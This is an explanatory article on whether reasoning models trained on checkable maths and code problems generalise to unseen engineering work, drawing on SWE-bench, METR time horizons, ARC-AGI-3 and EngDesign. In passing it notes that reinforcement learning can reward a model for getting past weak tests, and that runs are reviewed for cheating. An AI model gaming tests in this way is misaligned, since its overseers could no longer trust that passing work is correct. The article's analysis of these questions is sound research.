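# How reasoning models came to do engineering tasks they were not trained on, and what this shows about generalisation

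## What reasoning models are and what makes a task unseen

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out long intermediate reasoning, called its chain of thought, before it answers or acts. Developers make one by further training an ordinary language model, mostly on problems whose answers a program can check. OpenAI's o1, announced in September 2024, made the idea widely known. Within two years, reasoning models were doing engineering work that takes a skilled person hours or days, such as repairing faults in large programs, writing tests and running analyses. Nobody trains a model on each of these tasks individually. People disagree about why practice on one set of problems should help with the others, and part of the disagreement is about what counts as a task the model has not seen.

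### One task from start to finish

The Python library *requests* lets programs fetch things over the web. A user of version 2.4.3 complained on GitHub, the site that hosts its code, that calls were failing with a "404 Not Found" error, and pointed to a line in the file sessions.py that turns the call's method (GET, POST and so on) into text. When the method arrived as raw bytes, the line kept the byte marker and quotation marks as part of the word, producing a method name that no server recognises. *SWE-agent* (Yang, Jimenez and colleagues, 2024) gave the complaint and a copy of the library to the language model GPT-4 Turbo and published all ten commands that the model issued.

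A language model only produces text, so a program around it, called the harness, runs its commands and returns the output. The model first searched for sessions.py and found two copies, one of them left over from building the library. It opened the other, searched for the function named in the complaint, went to line 428 and added a check before that line to decode bytes into ordinary text. It then wrote a short script that sends a call with the method given as bytes, ran it, got back the success code, deleted the script and submitted the change. The change passed the hidden tests, which grade the work automatically and which the model does not see.

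The fix was correct, but a reviewer would still have sent it back. The harness's instructions were to reproduce the fault before fixing anything, and the model's first message included a plan to do so, but the model ran the reproduction script only after the edit. Nothing established that the script would have failed on the old code. The model also wrote its own check, while the maintainers' repair called a helper function that does the same job. The file already imports that helper in its first hundred lines, which the harness had displayed.

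Most tasks of this sort need more reading. The *requests* complaint is one of 2,294 that Jimenez, Yang and colleagues collected from twelve Python projects in *SWE-bench* (2023). The average project has 438,000 lines of code, the average complaint has 195 words, and the average human fix changes 33 lines. Each task has at least one test that must fail before the fix and pass after it, and a median of 51 further tests that check that nothing else broke.

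Many runs go wrong in planning. In *CodeScout*, Suri, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a model that spent 21 steps trying to fix a fault in Django, a framework for building websites, and failed. It succeeded in six steps when given a fuller description of the fault, written by a language model that had already gone through the code. Everything in that description came from the original complaint and the repository, so the model could have found it in the first run. But when Suri and colleagues told three models to write such an analysis themselves partway through a run, all three solved fewer tasks than they did without the instruction.

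A model may also need to revise its work, though it did not in the *requests* run. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported that one typical run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet on these tasks took 12 steps, while others took more than 100 turns of editing and rerunning. In many runs, the model confidently submitted a solution that then failed the hidden tests. Sometimes this was because it had patched only a symptom, or had solved the problem in a way the tests did not allow for.

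GPT-4 Turbo, the model in the *requests* case, was not a reasoning model, yet it solved 12.5% of the full set in this harness, so reasoning training did not create the skill from nothing. The harness also affects the results. On a 300-task subset, the same model solved 18% with the commands that Yang and colleagues designed for it and 11% with a plain command line. We can therefore learn little about either of two models from a comparison that also changes the harness.

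### Three stages of training

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns from a very large body of text to predict each token, a word or a piece of one, from the tokens before it. The result is a base model. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper in which the Chinese company DeepSeek describes its training method in detail, starts from a base model pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. These came from web pages and e-books and included a good deal of mathematics and code. Some of the web pages contained answers that OpenAI's models had written. The base model had therefore been trained on plenty of written-out reasoning before anyone trained it to reason.

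The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model is trained further to imitate worked examples. This is quick and makes the model usable, but the examples limit how good it can get. DeepSeek's researchers add that solutions written by people tend to leave out the checking and reconsidering, which are the parts a model most needs to learn.

The third stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The model tries a problem without a solution to copy, an automatic check accepts or rejects the result, and training makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. For mathematics, the check compares the final answer with a reference answer, and for programs it runs tests. DeepSeek's training set for this stage contained 26,000 mathematics problems, 17,000 programming-contest problems, 8,000 bug fixes from real GitHub issues, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions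 and 15,000 logic problems. It excluded mathematical proofs because they were too hard to check automatically.

In practice, developers may skip a stage or return to it later. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by applying RLVR directly to the base model. Its score on the 2024 AIME, a hard American school mathematics contest, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and it began to check its work and try alternatives, although it had been given no examples of doing so. Its answers also mixed Chinese and English and were unpleasant to read. For R1 itself, DeepSeek began with supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand readable examples, ran RLVR, returned to supervised fine-tuning on a broader mix, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that also rewarded answers other models scored as helpful and harmless.

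### One update, with numbers

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at one problem and the check accepts two. Each accepted attempt gets a reward of 1 and each rejected attempt gets 0. DeepSeek's algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, then computes an advantage for each attempt, which measures how it did relative to its own group:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

The mean reward is 2/8 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. An accepted attempt therefore has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and a rejected one has −0.25/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The update adjusts the model's weights so that the text of the two accepted attempts becomes more probable and the text of the other six less so, in proportion to those numbers. Two further terms in the formula keep any single update small and stop the model drifting too far from an earlier version of itself. (R1-Zero made 16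 attempts per problem on 32 problems at a time, for 10,400 steps, which comes to about 5.3 million attempts. It also earned a reward for laying out its answer correctly, which the example ignores.)

The advantage applies to the whole attempt, and training doesn't identify which step made it succeed. If an accepted attempt took a wrong turn, noticed the contradiction and started again, all three steps become more probable. Over millions of attempts at very different problems, the details of individual solutions mostly cancel out, and the model learns what successful attempts have in common. That could be a habit of testing results before submitting them, a knack for contest problems, or a way of getting past weak tests. Training reinforces all of these alike, but the testing habit is the only one we have good reason to expect to help elsewhere.

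When all eight attempts fail the check, or all eight pass, every reward equals the mean and there is nothing to reinforce. When exactly one passes, it gets a weight of +2.65, so rare successes are reinforced most strongly. RLVR therefore raises pass@1, the chance that one attempt succeeds, on problems where pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, is already above zero.

### From o1 to agents

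Reinforcement learning had produced superhuman Go players long before reasoning models appeared. According to Epoch AI's *The promise of reasoning models*, it was unclear whether that success would extend to complex language tasks such as mathematics, which seem to need broad knowledge of the world. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced o1 on 12 September 2024, showed that it did, at least for mathematics. OpenAI's previous model, GPT-4o, solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with a single attempt at each. OpenAI attributed the gain to reinforcement learning on the chain of thought but did not publish its training method. In January 2025, DeepSeek published a training method and a model that anyone could download.

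R1 could not use tools, which limited its usefulness to engineers. Running a real project's tests also takes a long time and holds up training, so DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to software engineering on a large scale, and it reported no huge improvement on benchmarks in that field over DeepSeek-V3, its ordinary model built on the same base.

The next step was to train the model while it acts. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, formally define the difference between this agentic training and the older kind. In the older kind, an episode has one step, in which the model responds to a prompt and receives a reward r(a) for its response a. In agentic training, the model receives only partial information about its surroundings at each step t. It outputs either text or an action, such as running a command, and the action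 changes the situation for the next step. Training maximises the expected sum of γ^t × R(s_t, a_t) over the whole episode, where R is the reward for taking action a_t in situation s_t and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In the simplest case, the only reward comes at the end. All ten commands of the *requests* run would then make up one attempt, and training would reinforce or discourage them together, depending on whether the tests passed.

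### Five ways for a task to be new

As far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, nobody had trained GPT-4 Turbo to do the *requests* task. But the complaint concerns software from around 2014, and the repaired library had been public for years when OpenAI collected its training data, so the model had quite possibly processed the corrected file. "Unseen" can mean at least five things, and the strength of a claim about generalisation depends on which meaning it uses.

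- *A new instance.* The particular problem and its solution are absent from training, though many like it are present. Jimenez and colleagues point out that a benchmark can guarantee this by drawing on issues filed after a model's training data ends. It is the weakest sense, and contamination, the presence of a benchmark's problems or solutions in the training data, defeats even that.
- *A new repository or format.* Jimenez and colleagues also released 19,000 training tasks, and took them from 37 projects that do not appear in the test. A model that trains on those and succeeds on the twelve test projects has coped with unfamiliar code. Changes of format go a little further. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey, lists variants of the benchmark in Java and other languages, variants with screenshots, and one that asks for new features.
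- *A new field.* The model has practised on software and now has to size a beam or lay out a circuit. Its pretraining will have covered the textbooks, so the knowledge is seldom new. The practice is.
- *A new length.* R1-Zero's attempts in training could run to 65,536 tokens at most. Anthropic found that many successful runs on repository tasks used more than 100,000. A long job can consist entirely of familiar steps and still fail, because errors accumulate and early decisions drop out of view. The usual measure here is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.
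- *A new kind of success criterion.* Training rewarded whatever passed the tests, and now somebody wants code that a colleague can maintain. The *requests* fix met the first standard and fell short on the second.

A task can be new in some of these five ways and not in others. Fixing a bug reported this morning in a popular Python library is new only as an instance, while a week-long redesign of a pump, judged by a senior engineer, is new in all five ways.

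It also matters whether a model has had no training on *this task* or no training on *this type of task*. People often claim the second when they have evidence only for the first. For software, the second claim was doubtful from early on, because DeepSeek's 8,000 bug fixes have the same form as the benchmark's tasks: an issue, the faulty code and a set of failing tests. By 2026 it is seldom true. The leading labs train their models heavily on coding, and open research is doing the same, with work such as *SPROUT* (2026), on reinforcement learning for long software engineering tasks, and *From Repositories to Training Environments* (2026), on turning code repositories into training environments. A 2026 model that repairs an unfamiliar repository has shown that it can apply trained coding skills to new code. That is useful, but it is not evidence that training in mathematics produced engineering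 skill.

### Two expectations

Shortly after R1 came out, the researcher Nathan Lambert argued in Interconnects' *Why reasoning models will generalize* that the gains from reasoning training would carry over to many fields. Lambert's argument starts from the fact that language models hold all their knowledge in fixed weights and produce one token at a time. A chain of thought lets a model work through a problem in small pieces and keep intermediate results in the text, where later steps can use them. This is not specific to mathematics, so training that improves the chain of thought should help wherever an answer takes several steps. Lambert also makes the more practical argument that the training teaches a model to use more computation on harder problems, which exist in every field. Lambert predicted that within three years reasoning models would be superhuman where answers are checkable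 and would beat ordinary models at their best in many fields where answers are not, though they would cost more to run.

The evidence available at the time was thin. Lambert cited OpenAI's safety research, in which reasoning about written rules carried over to unfamiliar situations, and R1's high rankings in creative writing and other non-mathematical tasks. But R1's training included much more than RLVR. On AlpacaEval, which tests answers to everyday requests, *DeepSeek-R1* reports scores of 24.7% for R1-Zero, 62.1% for the version of R1 just before the final stage, and 87.6% for the finished model. The last gain came from a stage that rewarded helpfulness directly. Coding shows a similar pattern. R1-Zero outperformed 80% of human competitors on the contest site Codeforces but scored 12.2% on Aider-Polyglot, which tests edits to code in several languages. The biggest single improvement on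 that test, from 25.6% to 44.8%, followed supervised fine-tuning on a mix that included code engineering data. Skill at contest problems had not by itself made R1-Zero good at editing code, although some of its errors were probably failures to follow the required format, since it was generally poor at following instructions.

Aidan McLaughlin had argued the opposite in late 2024. Reinforcement learning works very well for board games and protein folding, where feedback is clear and plentiful, but McLaughlin saw no way to supply that feedback for open-ended thought, such as grading a philosophy essay better than any yet written. A forum post, *The problem with reasoners by Aidan McLaughin*, reproduces the conclusion that o1-style models "do not meaningfully generalize beyond their training", along with some of the evidence. The early version of o1 did worse than GPT-4o at personal writing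 and no better at editing text, at six times the price. OpenAI's own comparison partly supports this, since people strongly preferred the new model for data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not for some language tasks. The post also includes a reply that training doesn't need a perfect check, only a way of judging answers that is slightly better than the way of producing them. Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* later made the more general claim that reasoning models do not reason reliably beyond the distribution of their training data, even on classic puzzles.

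Both sides argued mostly from mathematics and prose. Engineering lies between the two because only part of the work can be checked. A test passes or fails, and a simulation stays within its limits or doesn't, but there is no such check for deciding what to build or whether a test is any good. If Lambert was right, practice on checkable problems should improve engineering work even in fields, at lengths and by standards that the practice did not include. McLaughlin's view implies that the improvement should fade as the work moves away from what the labs trained on.

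## How benchmark scores on software tasks changed from 2024 to 2026

Software has a longer record of test scores from before and after reasoning models appeared than any other engineering field. The record shows a jump in scores, as expected if Lambert was right that reasoning training carries over to other work. But developers changed much else in the same period, so it is hard to say how much of the jump reasoning training caused. Most of the record comes from SWE-bench Verified, which measures how many bug reports a model can resolve, and from the time horizon, an estimate of how long a task a model can complete.

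### How a repository benchmark works

In a repository benchmark, as in the *requests* run, the model gets an issue and the old code, and its change must pass hidden tests to count. From August 2024, most model developers reported results on SWE-bench Verified, which contains 500 of the 2,294 tasks that Jimenez and colleagues had collected. OpenAI had 93 software developers screen the tasks. Three developers checked each task to make sure that the issue was clear enough to act on and that a reasonable fix would pass the tests.

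Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains how the research group runs the test. Each task starts in an isolated Linux container that already holds the other software the project needs. Epoch AI cuts off network access and deletes the project's version history after the date of the issue, because it contains the human fix. The prompt contains the issue, a token budget, a description of the tools (a command line and some file editors) and an instruction not to change the tests. Without that instruction, a model might sensibly rename a method and then fail because the project's own tests still use the old name. The model works until it submits its change or runs out of tokens. It gets no credit for a partial fix or extra credit for code that a maintainer would like.

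The reported score is the percentage of tasks solved, but developers have not all used the same tasks. Epoch AI leaves out 16 that do not run reliably on its machines. OpenAI used 477 tasks for GPT-5 and reported 74.9%. Counting the 23 missing tasks as failures would lower that score to 71.5%. The choice of tasks can therefore change a score by a few points, which is too little to explain the rise of recent years.

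### From 33% to 81%

GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the tasks in August 2024, using the best open-source harness of the time. OpenAI reported 41.3% for o1-preview, the early version of o1 that it released in September, and 48.9% for the full o1 in December. Its next reasoning model, o3, scored 71.7% in a preview that month, and the version released in April 2025 scored 69.1%. In November 2025, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 reached 80.9%.

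Reasoning training was not the only way to get from a third of these tasks to about half. In October 2024 Anthropic released an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was not a reasoning model. It scored 49.0%, up from 33.4% for the previous version. That gain of 15.6 points was almost the same as the 15.7 points OpenAI gained between GPT-4o and its reasoning model o1. Anthropic did not publish what it had changed.

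Differences in the harness also make scores harder to compare. DeepSeek's table of rival models lists GPT-4o at 38.8%, more than five points above OpenAI's figure. In February 2026, Epoch AI upgraded its harness, environments and token limits and reran important models, whose scores rose significantly. Its default chart now omits all the older results, because a line through both sets would include gains that came from Epoch AI's own engineering.

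By late 2025, models also had little room left to improve on the benchmark. Epoch AI had estimated that 5 to 10% of the tasks contain errors. If those errors mostly cause correct fixes to fail, they account for between a quarter and a half of the tasks that Claude Opus 4.5 did not solve. Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed", and contamination is another reason to distrust the last few percentage points. Opus 4.5's score of 80.9% is probably roughly the point beyond which the benchmark was no longer useful for comparing good models.

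### Two models from one base

DeepSeek published the nearest thing to a like-for-like comparison. Its ordinary model, V3, shares a base with R1, so neither size nor pretraining data can explain a difference between them. These are DeepSeek's own figures:

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 | Share of V3's failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (contest mathematics) | 39.2% | 79.8% | 67% |
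| LiveCodeBench (contest programming) | 36.2% | 65.9% | 47% |
| SWE-bench Verified (bug fixes in real projects) | 42.0% | 49.2% | 12% |
| Aider-Polyglot (edits to existing code) | 49.6% | 53.3% | 7% |

The gains shrink as the tasks move from contest problems to existing code, and bug fixes made up only about a tenth of the problems in R1's reinforcement learning. McLaughlin's view predicts this pattern of large improvements on the kinds of task a model has practised and small ones elsewhere. Even the seven-point gain on SWE-bench Verified is not purely transfer, since R1 had practised fixing bugs during reinforcement learning and had also been trained to imitate examples of code engineering.

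The comparison may also understate what reasoning training can do. DeepSeek had already fine-tuned V3 on solutions that an early internal version of R1 had written, so V3 had picked up some of the same skill. DeepSeek also ran SWE-bench Verified with Agentless, a harness that takes the model through a fixed sequence of finding the relevant files, writing candidate repairs and picking one. The model does not decide for itself to run something and look at the result, so a habit of checking its work helps less. R1's small gain therefore shows that contest practice did little for bug-fixing in early 2025, but only in a test where the baseline had already learned from R1's solutions and the harness left little room for checking.

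### How METR turns success rates into hours

A percentage score on a fixed set of tasks doesn't show whether a model can handle longer work. METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do without human help, therefore measures the length of tasks a model can complete. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the method and applied it to 13 models.

To measure a task's length, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do the task as fast as they can. The length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task that three people finish in 30, 60 and 120 minutes has a length of 60 minutes. If a fourth person gives up after three hours, METR does not count that attempt. Where METR has no reliable timings, it uses experts' estimates or the times of people who were testing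 the task for faults.

Next, a model makes six separate attempts at every task, with generally the same instructions and tools as the people had. Reviewers look through suspicious runs for cheating. METR then fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the length of the task:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and METR fits h and β separately for each model. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. β controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer.

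Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes. Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon at 80% success was roughly five times shorter than at 50%, which would be 12 minutes for this model. A factor of five is 2.32 doublings, and a success rate of 80% requires an exponent of ln 4 ≈ 1.39, so β is about 1.39/2.32 = 0.6. The curve then gives a 77% chance of success on a 15-minute task, 23% on a four-hour task and 14% on an eight-hour task. Because the decline is gradual, a model with a one-hour horizon will sometimes complete an eight-hour task.

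The horizon measures how hard a task is, though people often misread it as the time for which a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. Their chance of success also varies between tasks of the same length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was then about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, always failed about a third, and was inconsistent on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the code, so a two-hour horizon corresponds to two hours of a new contractor's work. An engineer who has worked on a project for years would do many of these tasks much faster.

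The 80% success horizon would be more useful than the 50% horizon for deciding what to delegate, but it is less trustworthy. The fitted curve has only two adjustable numbers, so when a model gets better at very long tasks, the whole curve flattens to fit the new successes, and the model can appear to get worse at the 80% level. METR (2026) acknowledged this in a post on the method's limitations. Tasks of equal length also vary a great deal in difficulty. A reanalysis, *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, concludes that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude once its statistical model accounts for that variation.

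### From one hour to 27 hours

METR re-estimated many of its figures in early 2026 using a larger set of 228 tasks. The first five rows below come from that work, and the last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 5 min | 3 to 10 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
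| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5 h 18 min to 66 h |

The intervals widen towards the bottom because there were fewer tasks left that the models could not solve. The set contained 19 software engineering tasks of more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once, according to Cotra, who works at METR. In May 2026, METR added a warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

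METR then built harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November that the best public models had reached a horizon of 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Growth from one hour in March 2025 to 27 hours in November 2026 would instead mean 4.75 doublings in 20 months, or one every 4.2 months. But the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks, and changing the tasks can greatly change a model's horizon even if the model stays the same. When METR enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and an early GPT-4 version's fell by 57%.

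Estimates of the growth rate vary less than that. Kwa and colleagues found a doubling every seven months between 2019 and early 2025. For models released since 2023, METR's older tasks gave a doubling time of 165 days and the newer ones 131 days (about 4.3 months). *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* also gives 4.3 months, with a 95% range of 3.7 to 5.1. Growth has clearly sped up since the early years, but it is harder to tell whether it is still speeding up, because the newest models have the widest error bars.

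Even people close to the data have struggled to forecast time horizons. In January 2026, Cotra's median prediction for the end of the year was 24 hours. After Claude Opus 4.6 came out in February, Cotra called that much too conservative and guessed more than 100 hours. METR measured 27 hours in November, which is far closer to the first prediction, though the harder tasks make this an imperfect test of either.

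Cotra also doubts that the measure will keep its meaning for much longer tasks. METR counts a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because the problems don't depend on each other. Debugging a complicated system is different, because each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier ones can understand. Cotra points out that month-long projects fall between these cases, since teams routinely split them into pieces. A model that can reliably do 80 hours of work might therefore manage much larger projects if other models divided up the work and kept good records. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, since dividing a six-month project cleanly enough could take two months. When a model generalises to longer tasks, its longer horizon could therefore reflect either a better memory for what happened earlier in the job or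 better organisation of short jobs that it could already do.

### Errors in the human times

All of these hours depend on measurements of how long the tasks take people, and there are few measurements for the longest tasks, where they matter most. METR's 228 tasks include 31 that take eight hours or more, but people had been timed on only five of those. The lengths of the other 26 are estimates.

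*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 29 November 2026) estimates how errors in the human task times affect METR's results. METR treats each time as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in the times widens the confidence intervals on the horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, because successful times alone understate the difficulty of tasks that some professionals fail. A systematic error would have the largest effect. If the times were all too long or all too short by as much as one person typically differs from another, the horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon could then be anywhere from 2 hours 19 minutes to 12 hours 16 minutes.

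The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because it depends on the ratio between models' horizons. If every task takes twice as long as METR believes, every model's horizon doubles, and the ratio between this year's model and last year's stays the same. Only an error that grows or shrinks with task length can change the trend. ErnestScribbler suggests one such error, which can't be ruled out from the public data. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the long tasks look shorter than they are. The newest models' horizons would then be underestimated, and the true growth would be faster than the measured growth.

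Each doubling of the time a task takes a human may not add the same amount of difficulty for a model. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped that assumption when refitting the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks, and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A 30-minute task is only slightly harder for a model than a three-minute one, while a five-hour task is much harder than a 30-minute one, although both steps multiply the length by ten. Part of the rise from GPT-4o's five minutes therefore required little gain in ability. The rise from half an hour to several hours, which happened after reasoning models arrived, is better evidence of a real gain.

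Errors in the analysis itself have been smaller. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curve, which lowered its estimates of recent models' horizons by up to 20% (METR, 2026). These checks do not overturn the claim of rapid exponential growth, but they show that the estimates are too imprecise to support a decision that depends on whether a model's horizon is 20 hours or 30.

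### The same trend in other fields

Most of METR's tasks are in software, machine learning or cybersecurity, where the labs train heavily. In 2025, METR applied the method to existing benchmarks in other domains, often with rougher estimates of human time. It found similar exponential trends, but the horizons differed greatly in length. Horizons for science questions, contest mathematics and contest programming were of the same order as for software, and doubled every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer through its screen, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software and reasoning tasks. The best models could then complete software tasks of about two hours, but only one to three minutes of this kind of computer use.

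So the skill of carrying a job through to the end, if it is a single skill, carried over only partly. A model that could do the equivalent of two hours' work on a program lost its way within minutes when it had to click on things. The similar growth rates could mean that something general was improving, or that the labs were training on all of these domains at once. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to range over several orders of magnitude. Its own tasks are also cleaner than most jobs, and models do considerably worse when people judge the whole result than when it is scored by tests.

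### ARC-AGI-3

A benchmark designed to be unlike anything in training should measure generalisation better. The ARC Prize Foundation built ARC-AGI-3 for that purpose. It consists of small environments that resemble simple video games and come with no instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the aim by trying things and watching what changes. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published in March, reported that people could solve every environment and that frontier models scored under 1%.

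Claude Opus 4.6, released the month before, had a software horizon of about 12 hours. The best models could therefore do more than a day of a programmer's work, but they failed almost completely at games that people worked out without help. At that point, at least, the skill that let models do long software tasks was not a general ability to make sense of unfamiliar situations.

By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models, according to ARC Prize results that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). Such a rise in eight months is hard to reconcile with the claim that these models cannot cope with anything new. But it is weaker evidence of generalisation than the same score would have been in March, because once the foundation had published the benchmark, any lab could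 build games in the same style and train on them. The model might therefore have been familiar with the type of problem even if the particular environments were new to it.

GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on the adapted one, so the difference comes entirely from the setup. If the adapted setup only let the model keep its earlier reasoning from one move to the next, then the model already had an ability that it couldn't show on the standard setup. If the adapted setup included hints about how such games tend to work, then people had done part of the generalising. The choice of setup also affects which model ranks higher. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79% on the standard setup, nearly nine points more than Astra, but comparing that 79% with Astra's 100% would reverse their order.

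The choice of harness does not always affect scores this much. When METR moved from its own harness to Inspect, a widely used open-source one, it ran five models on the same tasks in both. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon went from 122 minutes to 164, and Claude Opus 4.5's from 289 to 270. Every change in horizon fell within the confidence intervals, and only GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better in one harness. METR tunes the setup for each model on a few practice tasks, which probably removes the worst mismatches. The large effects seem to appear when a harness lacks something that a model needs. For an engineering firm, a low benchmark score may therefore reflect a poor setup, and a high one may depend on a setup the firm does not have.

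### Four causes in one curve

Between GPT-4o and o3, the time horizon on METR's tasks grew from five minutes to about two hours. The tasks, harness and developer were the same, which makes this a cleaner comparison than most. But OpenAI had added reasoning training, and it could also have changed the model's size, the amount of code in its training data and how much it practised with tools. OpenAI has not published enough for outsiders to know, and the same problem affects nearly every pair of points on these curves.

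A few comparisons isolate a single factor, each under particular conditions. DeepSeek's two models shared a base and differed only in post-training, and their scores on real bug fixes were seven points apart. Changing only the setup made a 30-point difference in the ARC-AGI-3 runs. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 16 points higher than the original without being a reasoning model, perhaps because of more training on code. No public comparison isolates model size, because the labs keep the sizes of their best models secret.

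Adding up such numbers to assign each cause a share would be wrong, because the causes depend on each other. A harness that lets a model run tests is useless if the model ignores the results, and training a model to check its work achieves little if it can't run anything. R1 had been trained to reason but didn't have the tools. Later models had both, along with far more practice on code, and their scores rose much further than R1's had. This is consistent with the causes multiplying each other's effects, but equally consistent with practice on code causing nearly all of the improvement.

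Epoch AI looked for a speed-up in overall AI progress and found one on three measures, concentrated in programming and mathematics. Labs had targeted both fields, and programs can check the answers in both. Epoch AI found no such acceleration on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual data without external tools, a setup that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on. However, the WeirdML data cover only about a year before reasoning models, so a modest speed-up could have been missed. This limited evidence matches what McLaughlin's view predicts. It also fits Lambert's view if training improves performance fastest on the tasks practised and more slowly on others. Distinguishing between the two views would require training copies of one base model on different kinds of task and comparing them on tasks that none of them had practised. No series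 of commercial releases provides that comparison.

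## Tests in mechanical, electrical and other engineering fields

Without such an experiment, the next best evidence comes from fields such as mechanical, electrical and chemical engineering, in which models have probably had less practice than in software. This is an assumption, because the labs do not publish how much they train on these fields. DeepSeek came closest to doing so, and its list of R1's reinforcement-learning problems does not include engineering design as a category. If reasoning training carries over as Lambert expected, R1 should still design better circuits and structures than V3.

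### A controller for a stirred tank

*Toward Engineering AGI* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced EngDesign, a collection of 101 design tasks in nine fields, from operating systems to robotics. Most design problems have many acceptable answers, so a program tests each proposed design against the specification, usually by simulation, rather than comparing it with a single solution. Each design passes or fails, and also gets a score out of 100 that allows partial credit.

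One task concerns a chemical reactor. Liquid flows through a stirred tank, steam heats it, and a valve sets the flow of steam. The model has to design a controller that adjusts the valve to keep the temperature steady, and for that it first needs a mathematical description of the tank. The task supplies a measurement: after a sudden change in the input, the temperature has covered 28.3% of its eventual change at 23 seconds and 63.2% at 36 seconds. It also prescribes the form of the description, a delay θ followed by a gradual approach with time constant τ. The share of the change covered by time t is then

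1 − exp(−(t − θ)/τ)

This is 28.3% when t = θ + τ/3 and 63.2% when t = θ + τ. The 13 seconds between the two measurements are two-thirds of τ, so τ = 19.5 seconds and θ = 16.5 seconds.

The controller must then meet four requirements. The temperature may overshoot its target by at most 10% and must settle within 150 seconds. The gain margin must be at least 7 decibels and the phase margin at least 60 degrees. These margins measure how much stronger or later the controller's reactions could become before the temperature began to swing out of control. A standard choice is a controller that reacts both to the present error and to the error accumulated so far:

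C(s) = K × (1 + 1/(19.5 s))

Here s is the variable control engineers use in such equations, and K sets the strength of the reaction. With K = 0.5, the gain margin is 11.4 decibels, the phase margin is 66 degrees, the overshoot is below 1% and the temperature settles in about 80 seconds, so the design passes. With K = 1, the margins fall to 5.4 decibels and 42 degrees, and the design fails.

No step here goes beyond an undergraduate course. The task is difficult because a wrong delay in the first half leads to a controller in the second half that doesn't suit the tank. In EngDesign's main test, the model also had to get everything right in one response, without first trying the design in a simulator.

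### Reasoning models against chat models

The newest models in the test came out in April 2025. The best of them, OpenAI's o3, passed 34% of the time. Its predecessor, o1, passed 29%, and GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model, passed 16%. Guo and colleagues told all the models to work step by step, so the chat models wrote out their reasoning too. That instruction barely helped GPT-4o, which passed 14.3% of a subset of tasks with it and 12.7% without it, a difference of one task.

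Training on checkable problems carried over to design, but only a little. The closest comparison is again between DeepSeek's V3 and R1. V3 passed 18% of the time, and R1 passed 24% or 26%, depending on which of the paper's tables one uses. In relative terms, R1's failure rate was 7 to 9% lower than V3's, about the same reduction as on edits to existing code and far smaller than on contest mathematics.

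The gains also differed by field. The table leaves out control and computer architecture, for which the paper gives conflicting figures for R1. The DeepSeek models did only the tasks without images, so their scores are not directly comparable with OpenAI's.

| Field (number of tasks) | GPT-4o | o1 | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating systems (8) | 4% | 38% | 0% | 5% |
| Digital hardware (17) | 10% | 41% | 26% | 38% |
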